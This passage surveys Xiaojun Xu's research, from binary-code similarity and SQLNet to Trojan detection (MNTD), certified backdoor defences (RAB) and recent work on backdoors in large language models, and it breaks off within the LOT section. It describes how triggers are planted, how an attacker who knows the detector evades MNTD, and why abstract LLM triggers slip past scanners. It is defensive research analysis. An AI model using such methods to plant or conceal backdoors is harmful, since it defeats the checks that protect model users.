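# Xiaojun Xu: career and research, from Trojan detection to language-model watermarks

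## Education, employers and early work with the Berkeley group

Xiaojun Xu is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning. Xu has studied how attackers can make a trained model misbehave and how defenders can detect this, and more recently how developers can mark a language model's output or remove behaviour from the model. Xu published with Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, while an undergraduate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Xu received a PhD from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2023 and then worked at ByteDance Research, a laboratory of the Chinese company that developed TikTok.

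### Career

The earliest record of Xu's career is three papers from 2017. *Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2017) lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University as Xu's only affiliation. *SQLNet* (Xu, Liu and Song, 2017) does the same, but adds in a footnote that Xu did the work while visiting Berkeley. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists both universities for Xu. Two Berkeley researchers, Chang Liu and Dawn Song, co-wrote all three papers.

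Xu then moved to Illinois for a doctorate. The university's public records do not include a starting date for it. Xu defended on 13 May 2023, according to *Final Defense of Xiaojun Xu* (2023), a calendar notice from the Siebel School, which houses computer science at Illinois. The university issued the dissertation, *Enhancing the robustness of machine learning models* (Xu, 2023), on 21 June.

Carl Gunter was Xu's adviser and chaired the dissertation committee, and Bo Li, then an assistant professor, was co-adviser and co-chair. The university library lists both as directors of research and as chairs, while the Siebel School listed only Gunter in those roles and Li as a committee member. The other examiners were Nikita Borisov of Illinois and Ce Zhang of ETH Zurich. The defence notice also lists Dawn Song on the committee, but the committee page of the filed dissertation does not, and neither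 document gives a reason.

The terms "advisor" and "co-advisor" come from the dissertation's opening pages, where Xu also thanks four academic advisers from their undergraduate years: Yong Yu, Weinan Zhang, Chang Liu and Dawn Song. Illinois restricts the official file to its own members, so the source for these pages is a copy of Xu (2023) reposted on DocShare, a document-sharing site. A repost is weak evidence by itself, but this one matches the library's information on the committee and the abstract. The 2017 bylines also support the naming of Liu and Song, but the repost is the only source for Yu and Weinan Zhang.

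The dissertation opens with Trojans, also called backdoors. A Trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a face-recognition system with a Trojan might work normally except that it always admits anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses. According to the paper index SciSpace, Xu's detector needs only black-box access, meaning that the tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights. Later chapters cover attacks on graph data and certified robustness, meaning a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change a model's prediction. Xu wrote papers in these years with Gunter, Bo Li, Borisov, Ce Zhang and Linyi Li, a member of Bo Li's group.

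*Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), dated 18 October, lists Xu at ByteDance Research. Yao is Yuanshun Yao, and Liu is Yang Liu, not Chang Liu of Berkeley. The same three wrote *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Yao and Liu (2024). Jinghan Jia and Hang Li, the latter also of ByteDance Research, joined them for *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, by Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), which was published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. That paper lists Yang Liu at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Xu, the corresponding author, still at ByteDance. This is the latest dated byline available, and it does not establish where Xu works at the end of 2026.

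Xiaojun Xu is a common name, but the Berkeley, Illinois and ByteDance work is by the same person. The acknowledgements link the Illinois doctorate to the Berkeley papers through Liu and Song. A single GitHub account, xiaojunxu, holds the code for the 2017 binary-similarity paper and the two ByteDance watermarking papers.

### Finding the same bug in different machine code

The most substantial of the student papers, which Xu and colleagues presented at the ACM computer security conference CCS in 2017, is about finding known vulnerabilities in compiled code. Companies that make routers, cameras and other connected devices build the same open-source libraries into their firmware, the software that ships inside the device, so one bug in a library can end up in hundreds of products. An investigator usually has only the machine code for those products, not the source code. The same source function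 compiles to quite different machine code for Intel-type x86, ARM and MIPS chips, and the result also changes with the compiler's optimisation setting. The investigator wants to start from one compiled function with a known vulnerability and find other versions of it among millions of functions.

Earlier tools compared control-flow graphs. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor executes straight through, and each arrow is a possible jump from one block to another. The graph changes less than the instructions do when code is compiled for a different processor, but algorithms that match two graphs node by node are slow, and their running time grows faster than the size of the graphs. Genius, the strongest earlier system, reduced this work by matching each function against a fixed "codebook" of 16 representative graphs and using the 16 similarity scores as a vector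 to represent the function. Its lead author, Qian Feng, is also a co-author of Xu's paper. Genius still had to run the matching algorithm 16 times for every function, and to build the codebook it had to compare every pair of graphs in the training data.

Xu and colleagues replaced the matching with a neural network. They called the system Gemini, years before Google used the name for its models. It turns each function into a vector and compares the vectors.

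1. A plug-in for the disassembler IDA Pro extracts the control-flow graph $g$ and attaches seven attributes to each block $v$. Six describe the block itself, such as its constants and its numbers of calls and arithmetic instructions. The other is its number of offspring in the graph. Together they form the list $x_v$.
2. Each block gets a vector $\mu_v$ of 64 numbers, all zero at the start. In each of five rounds the network recomputes every block's vector from the block's own attributes and its neighbours' vectors:

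$$\mu_v^{(t)} = \tanh\Big(W_1 x_v + \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} \mu_u^{(t-1)}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $W_1$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is a small two-layer network. Information about a block travels one step further through the graph with each round.

3. The network adds up the block vectors and multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, $W_2$. The result, $\phi(g)$, stands for the whole function.
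4. The similarity of two functions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1.

For training, the researchers used a "Siamese" arrangement: two copies of the network with identical weights, each of which reads one function of a pair. With $y_i = +1$ for a similar pair and $y_i = -1$ for a dissimilar one, training minimises

$$\sum_i \big(\cos(\phi(g_i), \phi(g_i')) - y_i\big)^2.$$

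Xu and colleagues labelled their data with almost no effort. They compiled two versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for three processor types at four optimisation levels, and counted two compiled functions as similar if they came from the same source function. This produced 129,365 graphs. They kept all compiled forms of each source function on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the network could not score well by memorising functions.

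They measured accuracy by detection AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random pair of functions from the same source above a random pair from different sources; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini reached 0.971 and Genius 0.913. Gemini was also ahead when the researchers tested large and small graphs separately, whereas Genius did worse than plain graph matching on the large ones. Genius uses an eighth attribute, betweenness, which measures how central a block is in the graph. To the researchers' surprise, adding it made Gemini slightly worse, which they put down to overfitting. Every function in the test came from OpenSSL and was compiled with GCC 5.4, so the result shows that the method carries over to unseen functions of a familiar library but is less informative about unfamiliar software.

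Gemini computes a vector from a finished graph 2,400 to 16,000 times faster than Genius, but that figure excludes extracting the graph, which Gemini does about eight times faster because it can skip betweenness. For the two steps together, the average speed-up was 386 times, leaving out disassembly, which takes the same time for both systems. Training time may matter more in practice. Genius took over a week to build its codebook from 100,000 functions. Gemini overtook Genius in accuracy after less than 30 minutes of training and reached its best accuracy in under ten hours.

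The firmware search relied on feedback from a human expert, which was possible because the network could be trained quickly. Xu and colleagues searched for two known vulnerabilities in the collection of 33,045 firmware images that the Genius team had used. They could unpack 8,128 of the images, which contained about 420 million functions. The pre-trained network ranked the functions by similarity to the vulnerable one, and an expert checked the top results by hand. The researchers added the expert's examples to the training data and retrained the network for five passes, sampling the new examples far more often than the old ones. They then ranked a random tenth of the collection again.

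Gemini needed only one round for the first vulnerability, CVE-2015-1791, and 42 of its top 50 results were vulnerable, compared with 14 for Genius. CVE-2014-3508 was harder because its patch adds a single instruction and leaves the control-flow graph unchanged, so the vulnerable and patched versions look nearly alike. After three rounds, which took an expert less than 12 hours, 41 of Gemini's top 50 results were vulnerable, compared with 24 for Genius. The paper reports that Gemini found an average of 25 more vulnerable images per vulnerability, but these counts give 22.5.

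These numbers do not isolate the quality of the vectors, because Gemini had an expert's verdicts on the vulnerability being searched for and Genius had none. Xu and colleagues would answer that being able to use such feedback is Gemini's advantage, since it is impractical to retrain a system that takes a week each time. That seems a good reason to use Gemini, but the AUC comparison on OpenSSL, where neither system had such help, is cleaner evidence that the network itself is better.

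### SQLNet: from questions to database queries

SQLNet translates an English question about a table into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and is unrelated to security. For the question "Who is the player that wears number 42?", the correct query selects the "player" column and uses a WHERE clause to require that the "No." column equal 42.

Most systems of the time wrote the query one word at a time, with each word depending on all the words before it. Training penalized a model for producing the right conditions in a different order from the training example, even though the order makes no difference to the answer. Victor Zhong and colleagues, in *Seq2SQL* (2017), had tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, by running the generated query on the database and rewarding the model if the result was correct. Their system raised execution accuracy, the share of queries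 that return the right result, from 35.9% for an earlier parser to 59.4%. Only about two points of that gain came from the reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues removed the ordering instead. SQLNet starts from a fixed sketch of a query with empty slots for the columns, operators and values. For each column in the table, the network estimates the probability that it belongs in the WHERE clause, regardless of which other columns are picked. A separate part predicts the number of conditions, up to four, and SQLNet keeps that many of the most probable columns. It then fills in an operator and a value for each. For each column, the network also gives more weight to the words in the question that are relevant to it, which the paper calls column attention. For example, the word "number" gets more weight when the column is "No."

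Xu and colleagues tested SQLNet on WikiSQL, a collection of questions and queries that Zhong and colleagues had released with Seq2SQL, in which the test tables do not appear in training. SQLNet returned the right result for 68.0% of the test questions and produced the right query, ignoring the order of conditions, for 61.3%. (The paper's introduction has slightly higher figures, 68.3% and 61.5%.) The gain of 9 to 13% over prior work claimed in the abstract is in percentage points. The upper figure is slightly generous, because it compares SQLNet's 61.3% with Seq2SQL's 48.3% on a stricter measure that counts a harmless reordering as an error. Xu and colleagues also rebuilt Seq2SQL, and their version did better than the original. SQLNet beat that version by 9.7 points when both were measured in the same way.

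They measured how much each change contributed to the gain. Their version of Seq2SQL got 60.2% of WHERE clauses right, or 61.2% if reordering did not count as an error. Predicting a set of columns instead of a sequence raised this to 67.1%, column attention to 70.0%, and letting the network adjust its word representations during training to 71.9%. So the paper's main idea accounts for about half of the improvement, and the last two points are unrelated to ordering.

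### An attack on models that look and read

The remaining student paper is the only one of the three about attacking a model, which makes it the closest to Xu's later research. It is about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose so that a trained model gets them wrong. By 2017 researchers could make these almost at will against image classifiers, which attach a single label to a picture, but they disagreed about whether more complex systems were as fragile. Another team had recently reported that images built to fool classifiers did not fool object detectors, which first locate the objects in a picture. Perhaps locating objects, or processing language, gave some protection.

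Xu and colleagues attacked three systems. DenseCap picks out regions of a picture and writes a caption for each. MCB and N2NMN answer questions about a picture. MCB uses the same network for every question, while N2NMN assembles a different one for each. Both compute an attention map, which gives more weight to the parts of the picture that matter for the question. The attacker had full access to the model's weights, a much stronger position than black-box access.

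Against the question-answering systems, the attacker starts with a picture $x$ and a question $Q$, chooses a wrong answer $y^t$ in advance, and looks for a picture $x^*$ such that

$$f(x^*, Q) = y^t \quad\text{and}\quad d(x^*, x) \le B,$$

where $f$ is the model's answer, $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures and $B$ is 20. The search adjusts the pixels step by step to make the chosen answer more probable and the model's current answer less so. It penalises the size of the change only as this nears the limit. The standard attack of the day, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, went on shrinking a change that was already small enough, and so gave up some of the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

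The attack on DenseCap failed for only 17 of 5,000 combinations of picture and target caption when success meant producing a caption resembling the target among the model's top five. When success required an exact match in first place, the attack worked more than half of the time for three of the five target captions. DenseCap still located objects correctly but described them wrongly, drawing boxes around plates and labelling each one "a window on a building". For the question-answering systems, success rates over 30,000 combinations of picture, question and answer were between 94% and 96%, about half a percentage point to one point above the Carlini and Wagner attack. The attention maps gave no protection because the altered pictures also shifted the models' attention, in one case from a stop sign to a street sign.

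These rates are for answers that fit the question. When the researchers paired questions with answers of the wrong type, such as a number for a question about colour, success dropped to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. No attack they tried could make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?" The models had learned which answers go with which questions, and small changes to the picture usually could not override that. The choice of picture hardly mattered. In a separate test of ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 pictures, the attack succeeded on every picture for nine pairs and on none for the other. The same six authors, Xu, Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu, Anna Rohrbach, Trevor Darrell and Dawn Song, published the paper in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

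## Detecting Trojaned neural networks

At Illinois, Xu worked on how to check neural networks for Trojans before use. The main result was a detector called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu, Wang and colleagues described in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. MNTD is meant for someone who gets a model from a stranger, for example through a website where developers share models. A Trojaned model passes tests on ordinary data, and the user does not know what the trigger looks like, which wrong answer it produces, or whether there is a Trojan at all.

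The buyer also doesn't know how the attacker planted the Trojan. Xu and colleagues considered four kinds of attack. In a modification attack, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training examples and gives them false labels. A blending attack does the same with a faint pattern spread over the whole example. A parameter attack changes a finished model without needing its training data. A latent attack leaves a Trojan that stays dormant until the buyer adapts the model to their own task.

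### How MNTD works

MNTD treats detection as an ordinary classification problem whose inputs are neural networks. To train the classifier, the defender first makes many networks, called shadow models, that are known to be clean or Trojaned. They do the same task as the suspect model but are trained on much less data, so they can be much worse at it. Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models for each of their main tasks, half of them clean and half Trojaned.

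The clean shadow models differ only in their random starting weights. The Trojaned ones need more variety, because the defender does not know which attack to expect. In what Xu and colleagues call jumbo learning, the defender draws each Trojan at random from a broad family. A training input $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big),$$

and its label becomes $y_t$, the wrong answer that the Trojan should produce. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. When $\alpha$ is 0, the pattern simply replaces that part of the input, as in a modification attack. When the mask covers the whole picture and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the result is a faint overlay: a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.28. The defender draws a new mask, pattern, transparency and label for each Trojaned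 shadow model.

The next step is to turn each network into a list of numbers. The defender sends a model $f$ a fixed set of $k$ queries and joins its outputs end to end:

$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \big[f(x_1)\,\|\,f(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,f(x_k)\big].$$

Xu and colleagues used ten queries. A model that recognises handwritten digits outputs ten scores for each query, one per digit, giving 100 numbers in total. A two-layer network called the meta-classifier turns these into a single score, which is higher if the model looks Trojaned. If the trigger makes the model answer "7", for example, its score for 7 might be slightly too high on several of the queries. This would be hard to notice in any one answer, but the meta-classifier can learn such patterns from thousands of examples.

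Clean and Trojaned models behave alike on most inputs, so queries chosen at random reveal little. In query tuning, the queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the weights $\theta$ of the meta-classifier:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;\theta}\;\sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}(f_i);\theta),\, b_i\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if shadow model $f_i$ is Trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and $L$ measures how wrong the meta-classifier's score is. Gradient descent works because every step from query to score is differentiable, so the defender can trace an error back through the shadow model to the query's pixels and change them to reduce the error. This requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. The defender only has to run the ten finished queries on the suspect model, so black-box access to it is enough. Without query tuning, AUC was up to 30% lower.

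Words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them gradually. For text models, Xu and colleagues instead tuned the numerical vectors that represent words and fed them directly into the suspect model. This requires access to the model's first layer.

### Results

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), spoken commands, Irish electricity-meter records and film reviews. They gave the attacker half of each training set and the defender 2% of each training set. (The paper's introduction says the defender had 2% as much data as was used to train the Trojaned model, but on these figures it is 4%.) For CIFAR-10, the defender had 1,000 pictures. Clean shadow models trained on them classified 39% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 61% for clean models trained on the attacker's share.

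The researchers compared MNTD with four other detectors. The closest rival, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), also judges a whole model. For each possible answer, it looks for the smallest change that pushes any input towards that answer. If one answer needs a far smaller change than the rest, the change is probably a trigger. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, which a buyer seldom has. STRIP mixes an incoming input with clean ones and flags it if the model stays confident.

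The table shows each detector's AUC for telling Trojaned models from clean ones. A dash means that the method does not apply.

| Task and attack | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, modification | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Digits, blending | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | ≤0.50 | 0.66 |
| Photographs, modification | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
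| Photographs, blending | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Speech, modification | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | ≤0.50 | 0.90 |
| Speech, blending | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | ≤0.50 | 0.86 |
| Meter records, modification | 0.98 | – | 0.56 | 0.57 | ≤0.50 |
| Meter records, blending | 1.00 | – | 0.93 | ≤0.50 | ≤0.50 |
| Film reviews, modification | 0.89 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | – |

MNTD averages 0.97 and comes first in every row but the last. However, the comparison with Spectral Signatures and STRIP makes MNTD look better than it should, because those methods were not designed to judge whole models. Xu and colleagues had to adapt them, and say it would be unfair to conclude from these figures that the two methods do not work. The comparison with Neural Cleanse is fairer. That method did well on digits and speech but hardly better than guessing on photographs.

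All nine tests also use modification and blending attacks, the two kinds the jumbo formula describes. No shadow model had exactly the same settings as a test Trojan, but the meta-classifier was trained on many similar ones. Its results on attacks outside the formula are therefore better evidence that the defender need not know the attack, and they are nearly as good as those from the nine tests. AUC was at least 0.99 on digits and 0.93 on photographs for parameter and latent attacks. It was at least 0.98 for "all-to-all" Trojans, which shift every label by one instead of producing a single wrong answer. Neural Cleanse scored about 0.52 on these because no single answer stands out. For larger triggers in new shapes, such as an apple or a heart, the meta-classifier's AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00.

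MNTD did less well on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues took six architectures for telling dogs from cats, trained the meta-classifier on five and tested it on the sixth. AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90. This experiment used only 32 test models per architecture and far fewer shadow models than the main experiments.

They also tried training the meta-classifier on clean shadow models alone, so that it would flag anything unusual. This worked almost perfectly on the meter records but was no better than guessing on the film reviews and one of the digit tests. MNTD therefore needs the Trojaned examples, and how well the jumbo family covers real attacks matters.

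### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its queries can use them to train a Trojaned model that gets a low score. In the researchers' tests, such models always evaded the ordinary version of MNTD and lost almost no accuracy. The simplest remedy is to keep the detector secret, but security researchers generally prefer defences that still work when the attacker knows how they are built.

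Xu and colleagues' answer, MNTD-robust, gives the meta-classifier random weights and leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only the queries, so that those particular weights separate clean from Trojaned models. An attacker who knows the whole procedure can practise against their own meta-classifier, but its weights and queries will differ from the defender's, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that evades one to evade the other. The defender can draw new weights often because the shadow models, which take nearly all the computing time, can be reused, and retraining takes only about two minutes.

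Against an informed attacker of this kind, MNTD-robust's AUC averaged 0.89 over the nine tests, with a low of 0.76 for blending attacks on photographs. Without such an attacker it averaged 0.96, so the randomness reduces detection performance only slightly. Xu and colleagues add that trying to evade detection sometimes made a Trojan easier to find, but MNTD-robust did worse under attack in all nine tests. Its results under attack were better in two tests only when compared with those of ordinary MNTD. The 0.89 average covers only the one evasion strategy they simulated. Unlike RAB, a certified defence against backdoors that Xu also worked on, MNTD does not prove that a model is safe.

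### Cost, clean data and false alarms

Each digit-recognition shadow model took about 12 seconds to train, so the full set took about 14 hours on one graphics card. After that, MNTD could check a model in under three milliseconds, while Neural Cleanse needed 57 seconds. At these speeds, MNTD takes less total time than Neural Cleanse only after checking about 860 models. This could suit a marketplace that hosts many models for one task, but hardly a buyer with a single model. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models already gave good results, which would lower the threshold to about 55 checked models.

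The defender also has to know the task and have clean examples of it, though these need not come from the same source as the suspect model's training data. When Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on a different collection of handwritten digits, AUC stayed at about 0.99. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten roughly matching classes from another photograph collection, with rockets for aeroplanes and camels for horses, and AUC fell to 0.83 for modification attacks and 0.94 for blending. The defender has to train a new set of shadow models for each new task.

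A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer has to accept or reject each one, which requires a threshold. If the scores of clean and Trojaned models follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 allows a threshold that catches about 85% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Half of the models in the experiments were Trojaned. If only one in a thousand were, then among 10,000 models the detector would catch eight or nine of the ten Trojaned ones and flag about 500 clean ones, or nearly 60 false alarms for every Trojan caught. Xu and colleagues expect most models on offer to be clean, and give this as a reason to run a detector before trying to remove a Trojan. It is also a reason to report the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which their main results do not include.

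### Later tests

The threshold problem turned out to be worse than this calculation suggests. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran MNTD from its published code. The code sets the threshold at the median score of the models under test, which works only if there is a batch of them and about half are Trojaned. Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models, which a real buyer could compute. Accuracy on digits and photographs dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing, although the AUC was still good. In one run the threshold was −4.69 and the median test model scored 15.70, so the detector must have flagged practically everything.

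The likely cause is that shadow models and real models have different training histories, which shifts their scores. Qiu and colleagues also found that the AUC itself can fall to or below the level of guessing when the tested models' training settings differ from those in the published code. They judged MNTD the least robust and most computationally intensive of three leading detectors, but found serious gaps in the other two as well. For example, they proved that Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with only two possible answers. They also argue that a buyer who can train thousands of shadow models might as well train the wanted model, but this is less convincing because MNTD is for buyers who do not have enough data to do that.

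Xu helped to organise another test, so it is not independent. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report on a 2022 competition with Trojans designed to be hard to detect. MNTD reached an AUC of 0.63 in the main detection contest and 0.50 in the final round, compared with 0.74 and 0.60 for Neural Cleanse. The best entries scored almost exactly 1 in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that Trojans that escape today's detectors may still be easy for future ones to find. However, the winners of both contests examined the networks' weights directly, which is impossible with black-box access. Entrants in the main contest could also learn from labelled clean and Trojaned networks supplied by the organisers, which a buyer would not have.

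*TrojanDec* (2025) tested MNTD on Trojaned image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features for other models to use. MNTD was not built for encoders, and its accuracy was 51% to 56%, little better than guessing.

Later researchers have kept using shadow models but tried to reduce the number needed. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only about 20. Its detector, BProm, adapts the suspect model to an unrelated image task by learning a border of pixels to put around each picture. Trojaned models adapt badly, and a meta-classifier detects this. Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. The MNTD figures match those in Xu's paper, so they probably copied them rather than measuring them again. BProm does not detect all-to-all Trojans reliably, although MNTD detected them well.

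### Backdoors in large language models

MNTD is hard to apply to large language models. It relies on thousands of shadow models for one known task with a fixed list of answers, but a language model has no single task, can answer in any words, and is far too expensive to train thousands of times. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes TABDet, which partly addresses the need for a known task. This single detector works across several language tasks and outperforms detectors built for one task.

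The broadest recent assessment comes from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, which ran a programme on Trojan detection from 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works less well as models grow. The other reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, which takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Clean models caused many false alarms because they can learn accidental shortcuts that look like Trojans, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors also tended to fit one contest too closely, and many were very sensitive to the training settings of the models under test, as Qiu and colleagues had found with MNTD.

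Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Their programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, so this is partly a judgement about systems they did not test.

Microsoft has since produced a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring fragments that may come from poisoned examples, and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), its developers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It is mainly for fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched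 Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test covered a single backdoor, of a kind the scanner is not mainly for, but the result supports the concern about abstract triggers.

Other methods do not search for a trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more quickly than a clean model does. The defender therefore needs a clean model for comparison, which may be as hard to get as MNTD's clean data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding a model's output back to it as input, which requires neither a clean model nor access to the weights. Of the recent methods, this is the closest to MNTD's original setting.

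The most promising results come from looking inside the model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues found internal features that different backdoors share, in three model families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing these features made the attacks less successful, which is evidence that the backdoors depend on them. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer-science institute, separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, but they knew the trigger in advance.

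A defender without that knowledge may still be able to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict when it would misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. Researchers had planted those backdoors for the experiments, and the same signal may be absent from another family of models or from a backdoor designed to hide it.

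## Robustness guarantees and attacks on graph data

In two other projects at Illinois, Xu helped develop certified defences, which rest on a proof, whereas MNTD estimates whether a model contains a Trojan and can be wrong. Xu also led two studies of attacks on graph data, one on detecting them and one on carrying them out.

### RAB: a proof against small triggers

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a certified defence against backdoors. Maurice Weber of ETH Zurich and Xu contributed equally to the paper. The defence is for someone who trains their own model on data that an attacker may have poisoned, so it does not help a buyer who receives a finished model.

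RAB adapts randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers had developed against adversarial examples. In the original technique, the defender adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. RAB adds noise to the training data:

1. The defender makes $N$ copies of the training set and adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every example in every copy.
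2. The defender trains one model on each copy.
3. All $N$ models vote on each new input.

The proof compares this vote with the result if the attacker had not added the trigger to the training data. If the trigger is small relative to the noise, no statistical test can reliably distinguish noisy training sets with the trigger from those without it. Training a model and checking whether it gives answer A is one such test, so the trigger can change A's share of the vote by only a limited amount. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best possible statistical test, gives the exact limit.

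Suppose that A gets at least a share $p_A$ of the vote, that the runner-up gets at most $p_B$, and that the attacker has added the same trigger $\delta$ to $r$ training examples. The trigger cannot change the winner if

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{r}}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the size of the trigger, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The safe trigger size grows with the noise and with the winner's lead, and shrinks with the square root of the number of poisoned examples. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is about 0.26 for one poisoned example and 0.026 for a hundred. The defender has to assume a value for $r$, and the guarantee has a small chance of error because the defender estimates the shares from a finite number of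 models.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models and a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1, RAB's certified accuracy was 24.5%, meaning that the vote was correct and provably unaffected by the trigger on that share of inputs. Weber and colleagues counted only inputs on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model, so an ordinary model's accuracy on them is zero. RAB's actual accuracy on these inputs was 42.9%, so it often resisted the attack even where this could not be proved. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which offer no guarantee, reached about 31%. On handwritten digits, however, Activation Clustering reached 64.3% and RAB only 41.2%.

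The proof does not cover most realistic triggers. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, a trigger of size 0.1 in a greyscale picture is one pixel changed by a tenth of the full range. A pair of glasses that fools a face-recognition system would be far larger. The proof also covers few poisoned images. With the CIFAR-10 settings, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models could certify robustness to a trigger of size 0.1 in only about two dozen training images. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the training data, or 50 images for CIFAR-10, and the proof covers tampering with those images only. It does not correct for false labels, because it compares two training sets that have the same labels.

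Weber and colleagues acknowledge that RAB covers only small triggers and that training so many models takes a lot of computation. They argue that the guarantee outweighs the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which was at most 0.3 percentage points on digits and about three points on CIFAR-10. For larger changes, they suggest following *TSS*, a 2021 paper that extended smoothing to transformations such as rotating a picture. Xu also contributed to *TSS*, but Linyi Li's curriculum vitae lists Li and Weber as its equal first authors. Weber and colleagues also found a version of RAB that needs less computation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples. This version calculates the vote exactly, without training any models. It certified 36.4% of the attacked inputs on a spam-filtering task but less than 2% on photographs.

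A month before RAB, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) had shown in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing could work against backdoors in theory, but found that existing methods had limited effect. RAB was therefore not quite the first proposal of its kind, although the paper describes it as such. Models trained on noisy pictures do badly on clean ones, and adding fresh noise to each test picture would weaken the bound. RAB's main practical improvement is to give each model its own fixed noise pattern, which the defender derives from the model's file and adds to every input. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, this raised certified accuracy for very small triggers from about 20% to about 80%.

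### LOT: building the guarantee into the network

In *LOT* (2022), Xu, Linyi Li and Bo Li turned from poisoned training data to adversarial examples. Xu led the work, which they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their guarantee comes from the design of a single network, so the defender does not need a thousand models or a vote among them.

The network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than its input does:

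$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le \|x-x'\|_2.$$

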